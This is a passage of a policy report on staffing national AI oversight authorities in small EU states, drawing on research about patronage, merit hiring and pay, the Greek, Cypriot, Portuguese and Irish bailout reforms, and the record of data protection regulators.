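In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero study a reform in Chile that introduced open competition for the job of public hospital director and raised its pay. Fewer patients died after the reform, and the new directors were more likely to have studied management. Because the government changed selection and pay together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

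This remedy is the closest to what an AI authority would need, since running a hospital takes specialist knowledge and good managers have other job offers. It also suggests that one well-chosen appointment can greatly benefit a government. In Brazil, political support counted most in managers' jobs, so a competition for the director's post would address the problem where it is worst.

A government can also discourage patronage without changing its hiring rules. Brazil's federal government has audited municipalities chosen by lottery. *Political Accountability and Bureaucratic Selection* (León and Santos, 2024) finds that the audits improved the quality of municipal staff, and attributes this to less patronage, more effort in recruitment, and stronger incentives for politicians to perform well. The lottery makes this evidence stronger than most, because the audited municipalities should not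 have differed systematically from the others beforehand.

The AI Act's check is much weaker, because governments assess their own resources and no one makes unannounced inspections to verify how many engineers they have. The Brazilian result suggests that random inspections of national authorities are worth trying.

### Higher pay

Pay changes who applies for government jobs, while most of the reforms above change who chooses the staff. EDI's *State of Science State Capacity* (2018) describes how the Mexican government approached a group of researchers in 2011 while planning a new development programme. The recruitment drive became a randomised trial that advertised higher pay in randomly chosen places.

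Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, found that higher pay attracted more able applicants, as measured by IQ and personality. They found no sign that it attracted people who cared less about public service, which is a common worry. Higher pay also led more people to accept the job and helped fill posts in remote or badly run municipalities, where people were otherwise reluctant to go. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* gives the sample as 1,920 people in 106 localities.

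The trial measured who applied and who accepted. Better applicants do not necessarily become better officials, especially if their new bosses ignore them.

Dal Bó and colleagues estimate a *labour supply elasticity* of around 2, meaning that 1 per cent more pay brings about 2 per cent more people willing to take the job. To apply this roughly to Malta, suppose, as before, that 57 people there could work in an AI authority, that it needs 20 of them, and that it offers €70,000. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the 57 would accept.

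- At €70,000, about three people accept (57 × 0.05 = 2.85).
- To get 20, the authority needs about seven times as many acceptances (20 / 2.85 ≈ 7.0).
- With a constant elasticity of 2, pay must rise by a factor of √7.0, or about 2.65, to roughly €185,000.
- The team then costs €3.7 million a year instead of €1.4 million, or about €6.50 per resident instead of €2.50.

Germany, with 8,350 qualified people and the same 5 per cent, would have more than 400 willing candidates at €70,000 and would need no increase.

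The calculation applies the Mexican estimate to jobs and salaries far outside the range it came from, and it leaves out foreign applicants, who would make recruitment easier. Even so, a very small state could probably afford the salaries. The harder problem is political, because its AI inspectors would earn far more than other officials, and perhaps more than the ministers they investigate.

Higher pay has another drawback where the party controls hiring. A salary of €185,000 would attract good engineers, but it would also make the post a valuable reward for a supporter. Such a government would need to fix its selection procedure before raising pay.

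### From teachers to AI inspectors

*What does the evidence tell us about merit principles and government performance?* (Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) is a systematic review of the wider research, a method in which researchers set the rules for including studies in advance so they can't pick the ones they like. Oliveira and colleagues found that merit-based appointment, job security, impartiality and professionalism go together with better government performance and less corruption.

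This finding agrees with those of Xu, Colonnelli and colleagues, and Akhtari and colleagues. It does not refute Toral or Brierley, because merit can be better on average and still make little difference in some posts. A review also has the weaknesses of the studies it covers, including any mistakes that expert raters share.

The larger problem for a government deciding how to staff an AI authority is that almost none of this research covers people like AI specialists. The officials studied are mostly teachers, headmasters, clerks, hospital directors and colonial governors. There are at least three reasons the results might not carry over.

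Colonnelli and colleagues found that Brazilian public jobs paid 14 to 23 per cent more than similar private ones, depending on the type of job, which is why supporters wanted them. AI specialists, by contrast, earn more in the private sector. A qualified supporter would therefore see a post in an AI authority as a poor reward, while an unqualified one might find it the best offer available. Patronage could do more harm in an AI authority than it did in Brazilian town halls if the authority does not check qualifications. If it insists on them, the party may lose interest in the posts altogether.

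**AI specialists are hard to replace.** A Brazilian town gets a somewhat worse teacher when the mayor gives the job to a supporter, but an authority may be unable to test anything if a minister gives its only machine-learning post to one. A small average effect on staff quality could therefore have a large effect on oversight. But scarcity also gives the specialist some power. A minister who needs her and knows she can leave for a company next month has a reason to treat her well, so she risks less by annoying him than a teacher does by annoying a mayor.

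**Results are hard to see.** Xu could measure revenue, and Toral, like Akhtari and colleagues, could measure pupils' learning. Those figures also let politicians judge their appointees. AI oversight has no comparable figure. If an authority records few violations in a year, it may be deterring them or failing to look for them. The politicians Brierley studied had a reason to protect skilled posts because bad work there would be noticed, but bad work in an AI authority might go unnoticed for years.

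None of the studies tests the effect of a small labour market either. Malta and Cyprus were British colonies for much of the period Xu studies, but the Colonial Office did not have to recruit their governors locally. The Brazilian municipalities are often small, but they can hire doctors from neighbouring towns, who don't need to learn a new language or move to another country.

The research is most convincing on hiring in general. Studies of close elections show quite clearly that parties give jobs to their supporters, and that the less competent supporters often gain the most. It is much less certain that the same happens in specialist posts. Brierley's results and the exception for graduate office posts in Brazil suggest that it may not, but the evidence on Brazilian actuaries and Kenyan councils suggests that it can.

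A single AI authority will never hire enough people for a statistical test of whether patronage affects technical hiring. But governments already employ thousands of engineers, statisticians and software specialists in tax offices, health services and statistical agencies. Researchers could use close elections in several countries to see whether party supporters get those jobs as often as they get clerical jobs in the same offices.

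## What the bailout reforms changed in Greece, Cyprus, Portugal and Ireland

Between 2010 and 2013, Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus could no longer borrow at rates they could afford, and took loans from European lenders and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The lenders demanded reforms in return, an arrangement called *conditionality*. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF, known as the troika, negotiated the conditions and checked progress before paying each instalment. The troika had far more power over how these states hired officials than the EU has over a national AI authority.

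The bailouts gave outside pressure a good chance to replace patronage with merit, but the lenders mainly wanted smaller deficits, and a civil service can become cheaper without becoming less politicised. Only Cyprus can show how conditionality works in a small state, because the other three countries each have well over three million people.

### Greece before the loans

When the crisis began, Greece already had a merit-recruitment agency, the Supreme Council for Civil Personnel Selection (ASEP), which parliament created in 1994 to run competitions for public jobs. Papaioannou explains that many fixed-term contracts and most promotions within ministries remained outside its control. Governments made heavy use of these gaps. *Merit recruitment, professional advancement opportunities and prosocial rule-breaking among public servants* (Hennessy, Choulis and Siakas, 2024) describes a decree that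 gave permanent posts to people hired on short-term contracts between 2002 and 2004, and puts the number of workers affected at about 200,000.

A 2009 law extended ASEP's supervision to state-owned companies, parliamentary staff and municipal workers. It also abolished interviews, which many Greeks saw as an easy way to favour a candidate. Greece signed its first loan agreement in May 2010, so the bailout did not cause this reform.

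The lenders' most effective hiring rule was crude and let Greece hire one person for every ten who left the public service. Later conditions also covered how people were selected. In 2016 Greece adopted a law strengthening merit competitions for public managers, and the European Commission concluded that the appointment system had been "depoliticised". In a 2020 report, the Commission also praised a ceiling on temporary hiring.

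### Where the favours went

In Athens in 2014 and 2015, Papaioannou interviewed ministers, members of parliament, officials, trade unionists and some people who had lost their posts in disputes over patronage. Of these, 96 per cent said political interference had been frequent or very frequent before 2010, and 80 per cent said the same of the years after, though the change varied by rank.

| Rank | Before 2010 | During the crisis | Main reason for the change |
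|---|---|---|---|
| Top posts, such as general secretaries and special advisers | Party appointees | Outside experts where the troika took an interest, party appointees elsewhere | Troika pressure |
| Middle managers | Many moved after each election | Most stayed in place | Hiring freeze and seniority rules |
| Junior posts | Party supporters | Merit hiring for permanent posts, favours for temporary ones | ASEP's supervision and its exemptions |

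Temporary contracts suit patrons because an employee whose contract expires every six or twelve months has to stay on good terms with whoever renews it, while a permanent employee can forget the favour. One member of parliament told Papaioannou that recruitment was now purely on merit, but a few days later answered a citizen's public request for help finding a state job by asking for a CV and promising to help.

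In senior appointments, the troika itself acted somewhat like a patron. Interviewees said it approved or rejected some general secretaries, especially in the finance ministry, and preferred people with academic or private-sector careers. These appointees resemble the programmatic technocrats of Latin America, experts whom a patron trusts to carry out a policy. They may have been better qualified than the party's choices, but their protection depended on lenders who would eventually leave. An ASEP interviewee said that eliminating patronage was not one of the troika's priorities.

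The percentages reflect what these interviewees remembered and believed, and some of them had reasons to exaggerate or play down the problem. The interviews also ended before the 2016 laws, so they are better evidence of how patronage adapted to the first years of the crisis than of how much remained afterwards.

### An independent tax authority

The lenders took little interest in patronage, with tax collection the main exception. The European Commission estimated that Greece had failed to collect about 30 per cent of the tax due in 2006. More than half of its tax inspectors were over 50. Harry Theoharis, a former head of the tax administration, said many cases never reached court because staff were missing or badly trained, or because their superiors had made political arrangements with the people concerned.

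Greece's first loan agreement required little change in how ministers controlled the tax service. In January 2013 Greece set up a General Secretariat for Public Revenue with some autonomy, but kept it inside the finance ministry. Governments then removed its first two heads. Dimitrakopoulos and Passas, in *The reform of the public revenue administration in Greece*, argue from 25 interviews that such decisions destroyed the lenders' trust. The lenders would have accepted a less independent body, but after the dismissals they insisted on a fully separate one. Parliament passed the law in 2016, and the Independent Authority for Public Revenue (IAPR) opened on 1 January 2017. Dimitrakopoulos and Passas conclude that it would not exist without the loan conditions.

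The law protects the authority's independence and its budget. The authority decides how to apply tax law in individual cases, sets its own audit plans and organises its own staff. Its budget can't fall below 95 per cent of its average ordinary funding over the previous three years. If it received €400 million, €420 million and €440 million in those years, the minimum for the next would be €399 million, so a hostile government could cut the budget by 9 per cent in one year. If the government paid only the minimum every year after that, the budget would shrink by roughly 2.5 per cent a year in the long run. A hostile minister would probably leave office before cuts at that pace did much damage.

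Choosing the head of the authority, the governor, takes several steps, which Okello, Markov and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Administration Reform in Greece*, set out:

1. The state advertises the post and its criteria.
2. A selection committee picks the eight strongest candidates. Its members come from ASEP, the Parliamentary Budget Office, the finance ministry, the Fiscal Council and a university, and at first the European Commission named two more.
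3. The authority's management board ranks the best four.
4. The minister appoints one of the four and publishes the reasons.

Management board members also go through an open competition, and a parliamentary committee must approve them.

The tax administration did not gain staff with independence. It had 7,627 employees in February 2016 and 7,254 in September 2021, a fall of about 5 per cent. The IAPR's operating budget rose from €411 million in 2017 to €507 million in 2025, a little under 3 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. The agency opened a tax and customs academy in 2017 and spent heavily on software, with help from EU recovery funds, but it still had very few people working on audits and investigations in 2025.

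Outsiders may also find the authority hard to question. It answers to parliament, but Dimitrakopoulos and Passas doubt that Greek members of parliament are able or willing to oversee it. The authority's head refused to give the two researchers data on its workforce, and they planned to ask members of parliament to request the figures.

### Why tax collection improved

Greek tax collection is much better than it was in 2010, but several of the gains have causes other than independence. The filing and revenue figures below come from Okello and colleagues, the arrears figure from the European Commission, and the VAT gap (the share of value-added tax due that the state fails to collect) from Carassava's *Greece Slashes VAT Fraud to Historic Low, Unlocking Billions in Revenue*.

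| Measure | Change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| VAT returns filed on time | 65–70% in 2010–11 to over 96% by 2014 | Compulsory online filing and automatic reminders, introduced before independence |
| Collection of tax arrears | Up 162% from 2014 to 2018 | New systems and outside technical help |
| VAT gap | 24% in 2019 to about 9% in 2024 | Digital reporting, card payments, economic recovery |
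| Government revenue as a share of GDP | 39.4% in 2009 to 49.3% in 2024 | Higher tax rates and a broader tax base |

Filing improved while the tax service was still part of the ministry. The VAT gap was still 24 per cent two years after the IAPR opened, and most of the later fall coincided with new digital tools. These dates count against the simple explanation that revenue rose because ministers gave up control. They fit a weaker claim by Okello and colleagues, that independence made it easier to build and use the digital systems, though a well-run ministry might have bought the same systems.

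Okello and colleagues don't claim to measure the effect of any single reform. The authority's governor, George Pitsilis, also helped guide their work. In 2015 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, said that studies of independent revenue authorities elsewhere had reached no firm conclusions about their effect on performance.

The authority's survival is stronger evidence. Politicians dismissed the heads of its predecessor within a few years, yet the IAPR has lasted through changes of government and the end of the loans in 2018. Ministers have also given it more work. The financial crime squad joined it at the end of 2025, and OPEKEPE, the agency that pays EU farm subsidies, was due to follow on 1 January 2026, according to IAPR (2026).

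OPEKEPE was at the centre of a scandal over subsidies that allegedly went to people with political contacts. An opinion article in To Vima argues that Greek patronage had moved from public jobs to subsidies. If so, politicians responded to the merit rules by finding another way to reward supporters. Moving OPEKEPE into the IAPR shows that the government trusts the tax authority, or at least wants to benefit from its reputation. The move is also risky because the IAPR now has to absorb staff whom other bodies hired and trained, while McDonnell argues that a pocket of effectiveness depends on able people working closely together.

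### Merit hiring and rule-breaking

Officials hired through a fair entrance competition can still believe that connections decide everything afterwards. Hennessy and colleagues surveyed 497 Greek public servants by telephone in December 2020 to test whether merit hiring was associated with stricter respect for the rules. Few people will admit to breaking rules, so the researchers used a *list experiment*. They asked respondents how many activities on a list they had done at work in the previous week, but not which ones. Some respondents got a list of three activities, such as talking about politics, and the others got the same three plus breaking a rule at work to help someone.

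On average, the group with the longer list reported 0.17 more activities, which implies that about 17 per cent had broken a rule to help someone. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.10 and a 95 per cent range from just below zero to about 37 per cent. It also doesn't separate clerks who skipped a pointless form from those who cancelled a friend's fine.

People hired on merit were no less likely to break rules. In several models they seemed more likely to, though this result weakened or disappeared in others. The belief that political connections decide who gets hired and promoted predicted rule-breaking more consistently. Hennessy and colleagues think that people who see the system as rigged feel freer to break its rules. The link could also run the other way, since someone who does favours at work may assume that everybody else does too.

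This seems to conflict with the Dominican survey experiment, in which public employees expected colleagues hired by examination to be less corrupt. Promotion may explain the difference. A Greek official can be hired through an honest ASEP competition and then find that promotion depends on whom she knows. Her career is then no longer separate from politics, and Dahlström and Lapuente consider that separation essential. At an AI authority, the equivalent of a small favour might be an inspector telling a seller which tests to expect.

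The survey provides little evidence about the people Greece has recruited since the reforms. The average respondent was 54, and the state had hired almost nobody for eight years, so most of them must have started work long before the first loan. It does show that existing staff still did not believe the system was fair after ten years of new laws. About 57 per cent thought political connections were important for getting a public job. Hennessy and colleagues conclude that the Commission's reports on Greece were too optimistic.

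### Cyprus

Cyprus took its loan in 2013, after its largest banks failed. It already had an independent commission for civil service appointments, but its staff appraisals were nearly useless for choosing whom to promote, because almost every official received top marks. The lenders asked for an outside review of the administration. Kirlappos and Iacovides (2024) write in *Inter-Agency Analysis of EU Specialised Administrative Services* that Ireland's Institute of Public Administration played a crucial part in the modernisation and reviewed several ministries, including education and health.

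Changing the rules took much longer. Cyprus's parliament rejected the government's first bills on appraisal and promotion, and passed a new appraisal system only in 2022, six years after the loan programme ended. The loan had put the reform on the agenda, but parliament needed a further incentive to pass the law, which came when the EU made the reform a condition for some of its pandemic recovery money.

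Kirlappos and Iacovides studied the offices in Cypriot ministries and parliament that handle EU business, which are probably the closest existing equivalent to a small AI authority. They received 52 completed questionnaires out of 130 in early 2023 and held ten interviews. All respondents had university degrees, and 62 per cent had a master's or doctorate. Yet 70 per cent said they needed official permission for almost everything. Only a fifth of the offices had tried to influence EU policy, and these had the largest budgets and the most staff.

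Kirlappos and Iacovides attribute the result to a centralised tradition that goes back to Ottoman and British rule. Neither patronage nor a shortage of educated people explains it well. Their historical explanation is hard to test by surveying current officials, but the practical problem is clear: a Cypriot authority could hire an excellent AI evaluator through an honest competition and still make her wait for a signature before she can ask a company for its data.

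A Cypriot law of February 2024 deals with patronage more directly. Ministers may still choose their own advisers, but they may not appoint their relatives by blood or marriage, and advisers must declare conflicts of interest. The presidency must also publish each adviser's name, pay and dates of employment. *Compliance Report Cyprus* (2025), by the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, GRECO, found that Cyprus had satisfactorily carried out GRECO's recommendation on advisers. The law makes political appointments public but doesn't require open competition for them. *Political clientelism, corruption, and democratic decline in divided Cyprus* (2025) still describes party loyalists as systematically infiltrating public institutions.

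### Portugal's shortlists

Portugal's 2011 bailout lenders asked for fewer managers and a smaller public workforce. The new government also set up CReSAP, a commission that runs competitions for senior posts in the central administration. This seems to have come more from the government's own programme than from the lenders. Senior posts were the right target because patronage in many southern European countries is concentrated there. In Greece, as Hennessy and colleagues note, it also reaches junior posts.

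CReSAP assesses the candidates and sends the minister a shortlist of three. The minister can choose any of them, which leaves room for party ties even if CReSAP ignores politics completely. Suppose 30 per cent of the qualified candidates are close to the governing party. The chance that at least one of the three is a party ally is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, so a minister who always picks an ally when there is one would give the party about two-thirds of the posts. With a shortlist of four, as in the Greek tax authority, the figure rises to 76 per cent.

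So the panel may have been fair even if researchers find that party members win most of the competitions. In this example, every ally who gets a post is qualified. A shortlist protects competence better than it protects independence, and an AI authority that has to investigate ministries needs both. Letting the panel choose the winner would bring the allies' share of posts back to 30 per cent. The Greek procedure is a compromise in which the minister can pass over the top-ranked candidate but must publish the reasons.

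Portuguese critics have also complained about acting appointments. A minister can fill a vacant post temporarily, and when the competition finally opens, the acting manager can apply with experience in the job, which may well impress even a fair panel. To prevent this, the law could bar acting managers from competing or let the panel appoint them too.

### Ireland

Ireland, by contrast, had recruited civil servants through open competition since the 1920s and used a committee to select its most senior officials since 1984. Its crisis therefore can't be blamed on ministers filling the administration with supporters.

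Ireland was still short of expertise. An independent review of the finance ministry, led by the Canadian official Rob Wright, found too few staff with advanced training in economics. Patrick Honohan, the academic economist who became governor of the central bank in 2009, investigated why the regulator had failed to stop reckless lending and found that supervisors had been too few and too deferential to the banks. Honest recruitment had given the country capable generalists, but some were reluctant to challenge powerful companies.

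Ireland started to rebuild its financial regulator before it asked for a loan in late 2010. In January 2010, the government put Matthew Elderfield, the former head of Bermuda's financial regulator, in charge of supervision. A law passed that summer brought supervision fully back under the central bank, which then hired many more supervisors. The loan programme added pressure and deadlines to a reform that Irish politicians already wanted.

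Senior appointments also changed in 2011, when people from outside the civil service became the majority on the selection committee. The change was meant to stop a closed group of career officials from promoting one another, rather than to curb party patronage.

### What the freezes did to specialists

All four governments cut pay and limited hiring. In Greece, more than 400,000 public servants lost a fifth of their wages, and by the Commission's count public employment fell by over 25 per cent between 2009 and 2015.

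A freeze of this kind makes it very hard to bring in new skills. An office of 200 people that loses 5 per cent of its staff each year and can replace one leaver in ten would have about 159 people after five years, and only four or five of them would be new. If the office also needs lawyers, accountants and a driver, it may not hire any data specialists.

One Greek manager told Papaioannou that after the first cuts nobody was left to test incoming samples. The shortage also made the manager feel secure for the first time, because no one else in the region could take over the job after an election.

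The cuts also reduced training and outside contacts. In the Cypriot survey, 85 per cent of respondents said that the financial and health crises had restricted recruitment, and 60 per cent said the same of training. Some offices had too few people to take part in EU programmes and committees. In Greece, the lenders wanted a special unit to audit the 1,000 largest taxpayers, but Okello and colleagues report that the unit lacked staff and faced resistance inside the tax service, so its early results were poor. The lenders' own limits on hiring made it harder to recruit specialists for the work they wanted done.

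The effect of pay cuts is harder to judge. At the elasticity of 2 estimated in Mexico, a 20 per cent cut would reduce the number of people willing to take a public job by 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²). But private wages fell too, and a secure public job looked better to many people during a deep recession. Specialists with skills in demand abroad had less reason to accept lower pay in exchange for security, because they could emigrate.

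Ireland handled this better by making exceptions. It had a general ban on recruitment from 2009, but the central bank kept hiring supervisors, and in 2012 the government created a service to recruit economists and policy analysts for its ministries. Greece eventually made exceptions too, but Papaioannou mentions them only for health and education.

The hiring freeze also makes it harder to judge whether patronage declined, because a party with no jobs to give can't give them to its supporters, even if its habits haven't changed. One of Papaioannou's interviewees said that the motive for patronage remained because the institutions and political elites were the same. The years after Greece resumed normal hiring are a better test. Personnel records from those years, matched to party membership as in the Brazilian studies, could show whether ASEP's competitions prevented patronage.

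### Lasting institutions or compliance on paper

The IAPR is the best example for the hopeful reading, that the loans forced governments to build institutions that outlived the lenders. There is also good reason not to generalise from it. *Improving tax collection through depoliticisation* (Dimitrakopoulos and Passas, 2019) called it the only structural reform of the Greek administration carried out in full since the crisis, which is a poor rate of success for nine years of close supervision.

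The sceptical reading is that governments passed the laws the lenders wanted and carried on much as before. *From Rhetoric to Implementation* (2026), an article on EU rule-of-law reforms, explains why this is easy: a government can change formal structures within one political cycle, but habits and professional standards change much more slowly. The contrast between the Commission's praise for Greek merit laws and what Greek officials said in the survey fits this reading. Cyprus fits it less well, because for years it didn't pass the laws.

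Both readings are right about different parts of the state. The lenders needed tax revenue to be repaid, so they kept returning to the tax service and made their demands stricter each time a government backtracked. They had much less at stake in who became a head of department in the culture ministry. This matches Hickey's finding that rulers protect an agency when they need what it produces, except that here the protectors were foreign creditors. Ireland and Portugal show that a government can also reform appointments because it wants to, in which case the lenders' contribution is hard to measure.

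No lender needs the output of an AI authority, so its protection would have to come from within the country. A government that wants a strong authority can still copy the parts of the Greek design that don't depend on creditors, such as the minimum budget and the outside members on the selection committee. The government would also have to decide who checks the authority's work. Greece gave that job to its parliament, which may not be able to do it well.

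## The record of technical regulators in small EU states

Few AI authorities in small EU states have worked long enough to leave a record, but data protection authorities, bank supervisors and cybersecurity agencies have. Like AI authorities, these regulators need scarce specialists, deal with companies far richer than themselves and sometimes have to act against their own government.

Data protection is the closest precedent because the law gives every country the same job. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and requires each member state to have an independent authority that can investigate and fine companies and, where national law allows, public bodies. Comparing these authorities in five countries also avoids choosing only regulators that made the news. The banking cases, Pilatus in Malta and ABLV in Latvia, are a less fair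 sample because they are known only for what went wrong.

### Five data protection authorities

The national authorities settle their disputes in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which also collects figures on the authorities. The figures below for fines in 2025 come from the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The budget figures come from EDPB (2023) and include what the authorities expected to receive in 2024.

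| Country | Budget growth, 2020–2024 | Fines in 2025 | Best-known fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 64% | 4, worth €530.8 million | €1.2 billion, Meta, 2023 |
| Luxembourg | 34% | 7, worth €216,061 | €746 million, Amazon, 2021 |
| Estonia | 93% | 5, worth €3.1 million | €3 million, Allium UPI, 2025 |
| Cyprus | 130% | 13, worth €92,500 | €925,000, WiSpear, 2021 |
| Malta | 36% | 2, worth €22,500 | €65,000, C-Planet, 2022 |

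A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the *lead authority*, the one in the country where it has its main European office. Meta and TikTok are based in Ireland and Amazon in Luxembourg, so each country's total fines depend more on where companies are based than on how strict the authorities are. One fine against TikTok makes up nearly all of Ireland's total for 2025.

The smaller fines can be more revealing. Cyprus fined WiSpear, which had driven a van full of surveillance equipment around the country. Malta fined C-Planet, which had left a database of more than 330,000 Maltese voters, including their presumed party preference, open on the internet. Estonia fined Allium UPI, a wholesaler of medical goods that had poorly protected its customers' data. Estonian law has no administrative fines of the usual kind, so the country's authority has to treat such cases as misdemeanours,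 which is slower.

Malta's data protection authority, the Office of the Information and Data Protection Commissioner (IDPC), had 11 employees according to its *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2024* (2025): six in the legal unit, two in the technical unit and three in administration. Technical staff made up 18 per cent of the total, nearly twice the EU average of 9.7 per cent that a campaign group had calculated in 2021. But losing one of the two technical employees would halve the office's technical staff.

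Malta's small data protection office leads many European cases because the country is home to many online gambling companies. It handled 517 cases as lead authority in 2025, or about 47 for each of its 11 employees, up from 252 cases the year before (IDPC, 2026). Most of the cross-border cases concerned people asking for a copy of their data, which a lawyer can usually handle without testing software.

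Malta's size does not fully explain why the office is so small. Fixed costs should make a very small state spend more per resident than a larger one, but Malta spends less than Ireland. The Maltese government allocated the office €750,000 in 2024, about €1.30 per resident, while Ireland spent about €5.40 per resident on its authority in 2025. Ireland supervises the largest platforms, so it may need to spend more per resident. Still, at Ireland's rate Malta's office would have had about €3.1 million, more than twice the cost of the hypothetical team of 20 specialists at €70,000 each.

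Larger countries have shortages too. The vast majority of authorities told the EDPB that they lacked resources, and 57 per cent said they were not properly equipped to take part in joint European work.

### Ireland and the large platforms

Ireland is larger than the other four countries, but its Data Protection Commission (DPC) has had to regulate some of the world's richest companies with a modest staff. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, called the DPC the bottleneck of European enforcement. The group's *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) reported that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved.

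ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* quotes the DPC's reply that it had received more than 1,200 complaints from other countries' authorities and had resolved over 600. Both figures can be right, because the ICCL counted major cases and the DPC counted complaints of every size. The DPC added that no authority could have every technical skill in-house. It had just arranged to buy specialist help from five companies, under a framework worth over €2 million.

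A lack of resources is a weaker defence against later criticism of the DPC's decisions. Other authorities had overruled 67 per cent of its decisions in EU cases by 2023, according to ICCL's *5 years* (2023). The DPC proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million in its draft decision, then imposed €225 million after the EDPB intervened. Its draft decision on Meta's transfers of data to the United States proposed no fine, but the EDPB ordered one, which came to €1.2 billion. Setting a higher fine takes no more investigators than setting a lower one, so these disagreements were about judgement or will. The DPC also challenged in court the EDPB's power to order it to investigate further, and lost in January 2025.

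One defence of a cautious regulator is that a fine is worth little if the company overturns it on appeal. In a budget request reported in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025), Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) called the criticism of recent years "unfair". It pointed out that the European Commission had 270 people and €55 million for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, while the DPC had 280 people and €29.4 million for all its work.

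Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has grown since it was first criticised. It had 145 staff in 2020 and 295 at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and earlier figures from the European Data Protection Board. Departures fell from 45 in 2022, nearly a quarter of the workforce, to 22 in 2025, about 8 per cent. The DPC has also held recruitment competitions for "regulatory technologists" and started to fit out a laboratory for investigations.

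Results have improved but still come slowly. The TikTok inquiry, into transfers of users' data to China, began in September 2021 and ended in April 2025 with a €530 million fine that the other authorities accepted. The EDPB did not have to settle any dispute with a binding decision that year. But the DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and closed only 11,734. Complainants had begun to use AI, which made their paperwork longer and more complicated.

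A smaller Irish case, in which the regulator acted against its own government, may be the most useful precedent for AI oversight. The Department of Social Protection had used facial matching software to issue public services cards. In June 2025, after an inquiry of almost four years, the DPC fined the department €550,000 and ordered it to stop processing this biometric data within nine months unless it could identify a lawful basis. An AI authority would have to do much the same if it found that a ministry's CV-ranking tool was unlawful.

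Ireland's critics worry more about ties to industry than about party patronage. In October 2025 the Data Protection Commission gained a third commissioner, Niamh Sweeney, who had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp. A regulator with that background knows how the companies work but may find it harder to convince the public that she will be strict with them.

### Replacing a commissioner

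Cyprus's data protection commissioner, Irene Loizidou Nicolaidou, had unusual standing abroad as a vice-president of the European Data Protection Board, elected in 2023 for five years. Her Cypriot term was due to end on 27 September 2025, and in August she wrote to President Nikos Christodoulides to ask for another. Politis' *Questions Over Appointment of New Personal Data Protection Commissioner* (2025), a critical newspaper account, reports that he never replied.

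On 17 September the president appointed Maria Christofidou, provincial secretary of the women's wing of Democratic Rally (DISY), a party outside the government. She told Politis that she first heard of it two days earlier, when the president called to ask whether she would accept. The justice minister, who by law proposes the commissioner, reportedly learned who it would be only shortly before. He left the cabinet meeting to call Nicolaidou so that she would not learn from the media that she had lost the post.

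Christofidou is a lawyer who runs a general practice and has a master's degree in European law. She has served on the board of the state broadcaster and on the bar association's anti-corruption committee. Politis found no earlier work or study specifically in data protection. Asked why she had accepted the role despite her party post, she said that she wanted to serve her country and that "this role is above parties and factions".

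Article 53 of the GDPR lets a country's parliament, government, head of state or an independent body appoint the commissioner through a transparent procedure. The commissioner must have the necessary qualifications, experience and skills, particularly in data protection. Politis takes "transparent" to mean a public call for applicants and a reasoned choice, though Article 53 does not spell this out. Cypriot law sets no exact qualifications, so a government can argue that a lawyer with European training is qualified enough. It is much harder to argue that a procedure was transparent if the responsible minister did not know the outcome.

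The GDPR does little to prevent this kind of replacement. It protects commissioners from dismissal during their term unless they commit serious misconduct or no longer meet the conditions for the job. When the term ends, the government needs no reason to choose someone else. A commissioner who hopes for a second term has an incentive not to annoy the people who will decide.

The appointment was not typical patronage, because the president chose someone from a party that was not supporting him. Politis speculates that he was thinking of his re-election in 2028. The country lost influence as a result. Nicolaidou held the EDPB post in a personal capacity and could not keep it after leaving office, and a meeting with the EU's justice commissioner planned for January 2026 was cancelled.

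After the parliamentary elections of May 2026, Christofidou's office was investigating 24 complaints, 21 about candidates and three about parties, according to KiprInform's *Data protection commissioner investigates 24 election-related complaints* (2026). Most concerned unsolicited calls and messages. The investigation shows that the office is willing to open such cases. The outcomes will be a better test, particularly if DISY or its candidates are among those involved.

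Cyprus has had trouble with funding as well as appointments. *Cyprus' Approach to the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the head of the broadcasting authority told parliament that, without more staff and funding, the authority could not do the job the new law would give it. The communications commissioner had similar doubts. The finance ministry answered that there was no political decision to ask for an additional budget. Cyprus passed the law in July 2025, about 17 months after the EU's deadline.

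Malta replaced its data protection commissioner in April 2026. The government announced the change in its gazette six days before Ian Deguara's term ended, according to the IDPC's *Statement of the Information and Data Protection Commissioner* (2026). Deguara had studied computing and management and had worked in the office since 2002. His successor, Reno Borg, is a lawyer who had worked for the attorney general and had been Malta's first arbiter for financial services, according to MLex's *Borg takes office as Malta’s new Data Protection Commissioner* (2026). Borg has plenty of experience in public office, but the authority, which has two technical employees, lost a leader with a technical degree.

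Within months Borg had to rule on a news site's request for the contract of a retired judge and former deputy leader of the governing Labour party, who had taken a new state post at an estimated cost of €105,000 a year. Borg upheld the refusal by the president's office to release it, according to The Shift's *Toni Abela’s €105,000 taxpayer-funded contract beyond reach of FOI law* (2026). The office said it did not hold the contract. If so, a fully independent commissioner might have reached the same decision.

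Luxembourg is even smaller than Cyprus, yet it chose the new president of its data protection authority after a public call for applications. Chronicle.lu's *Government Appoints New President, Commissioner of CNPD* (2026) reports that Philippe Ney was to take over in November 2026 for a six-year term, renewable once. The government still made the final choice, but other qualified people could at least apply. The same Article 53 applies in all three countries, so the law alone cannot explain why their procedures differ.

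### Pilatus Bank

Pilatus, a private bank in Malta that served mostly wealthy foreigners, received its licence in January 2014. The Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) licensed and supervised banks, while the Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit (FIAU) checked whether they guarded against money laundering. The account of what followed comes from the *Recommendation to the Maltese Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit* (2018), which the European Banking Authority (EBA) wrote after an investigation.

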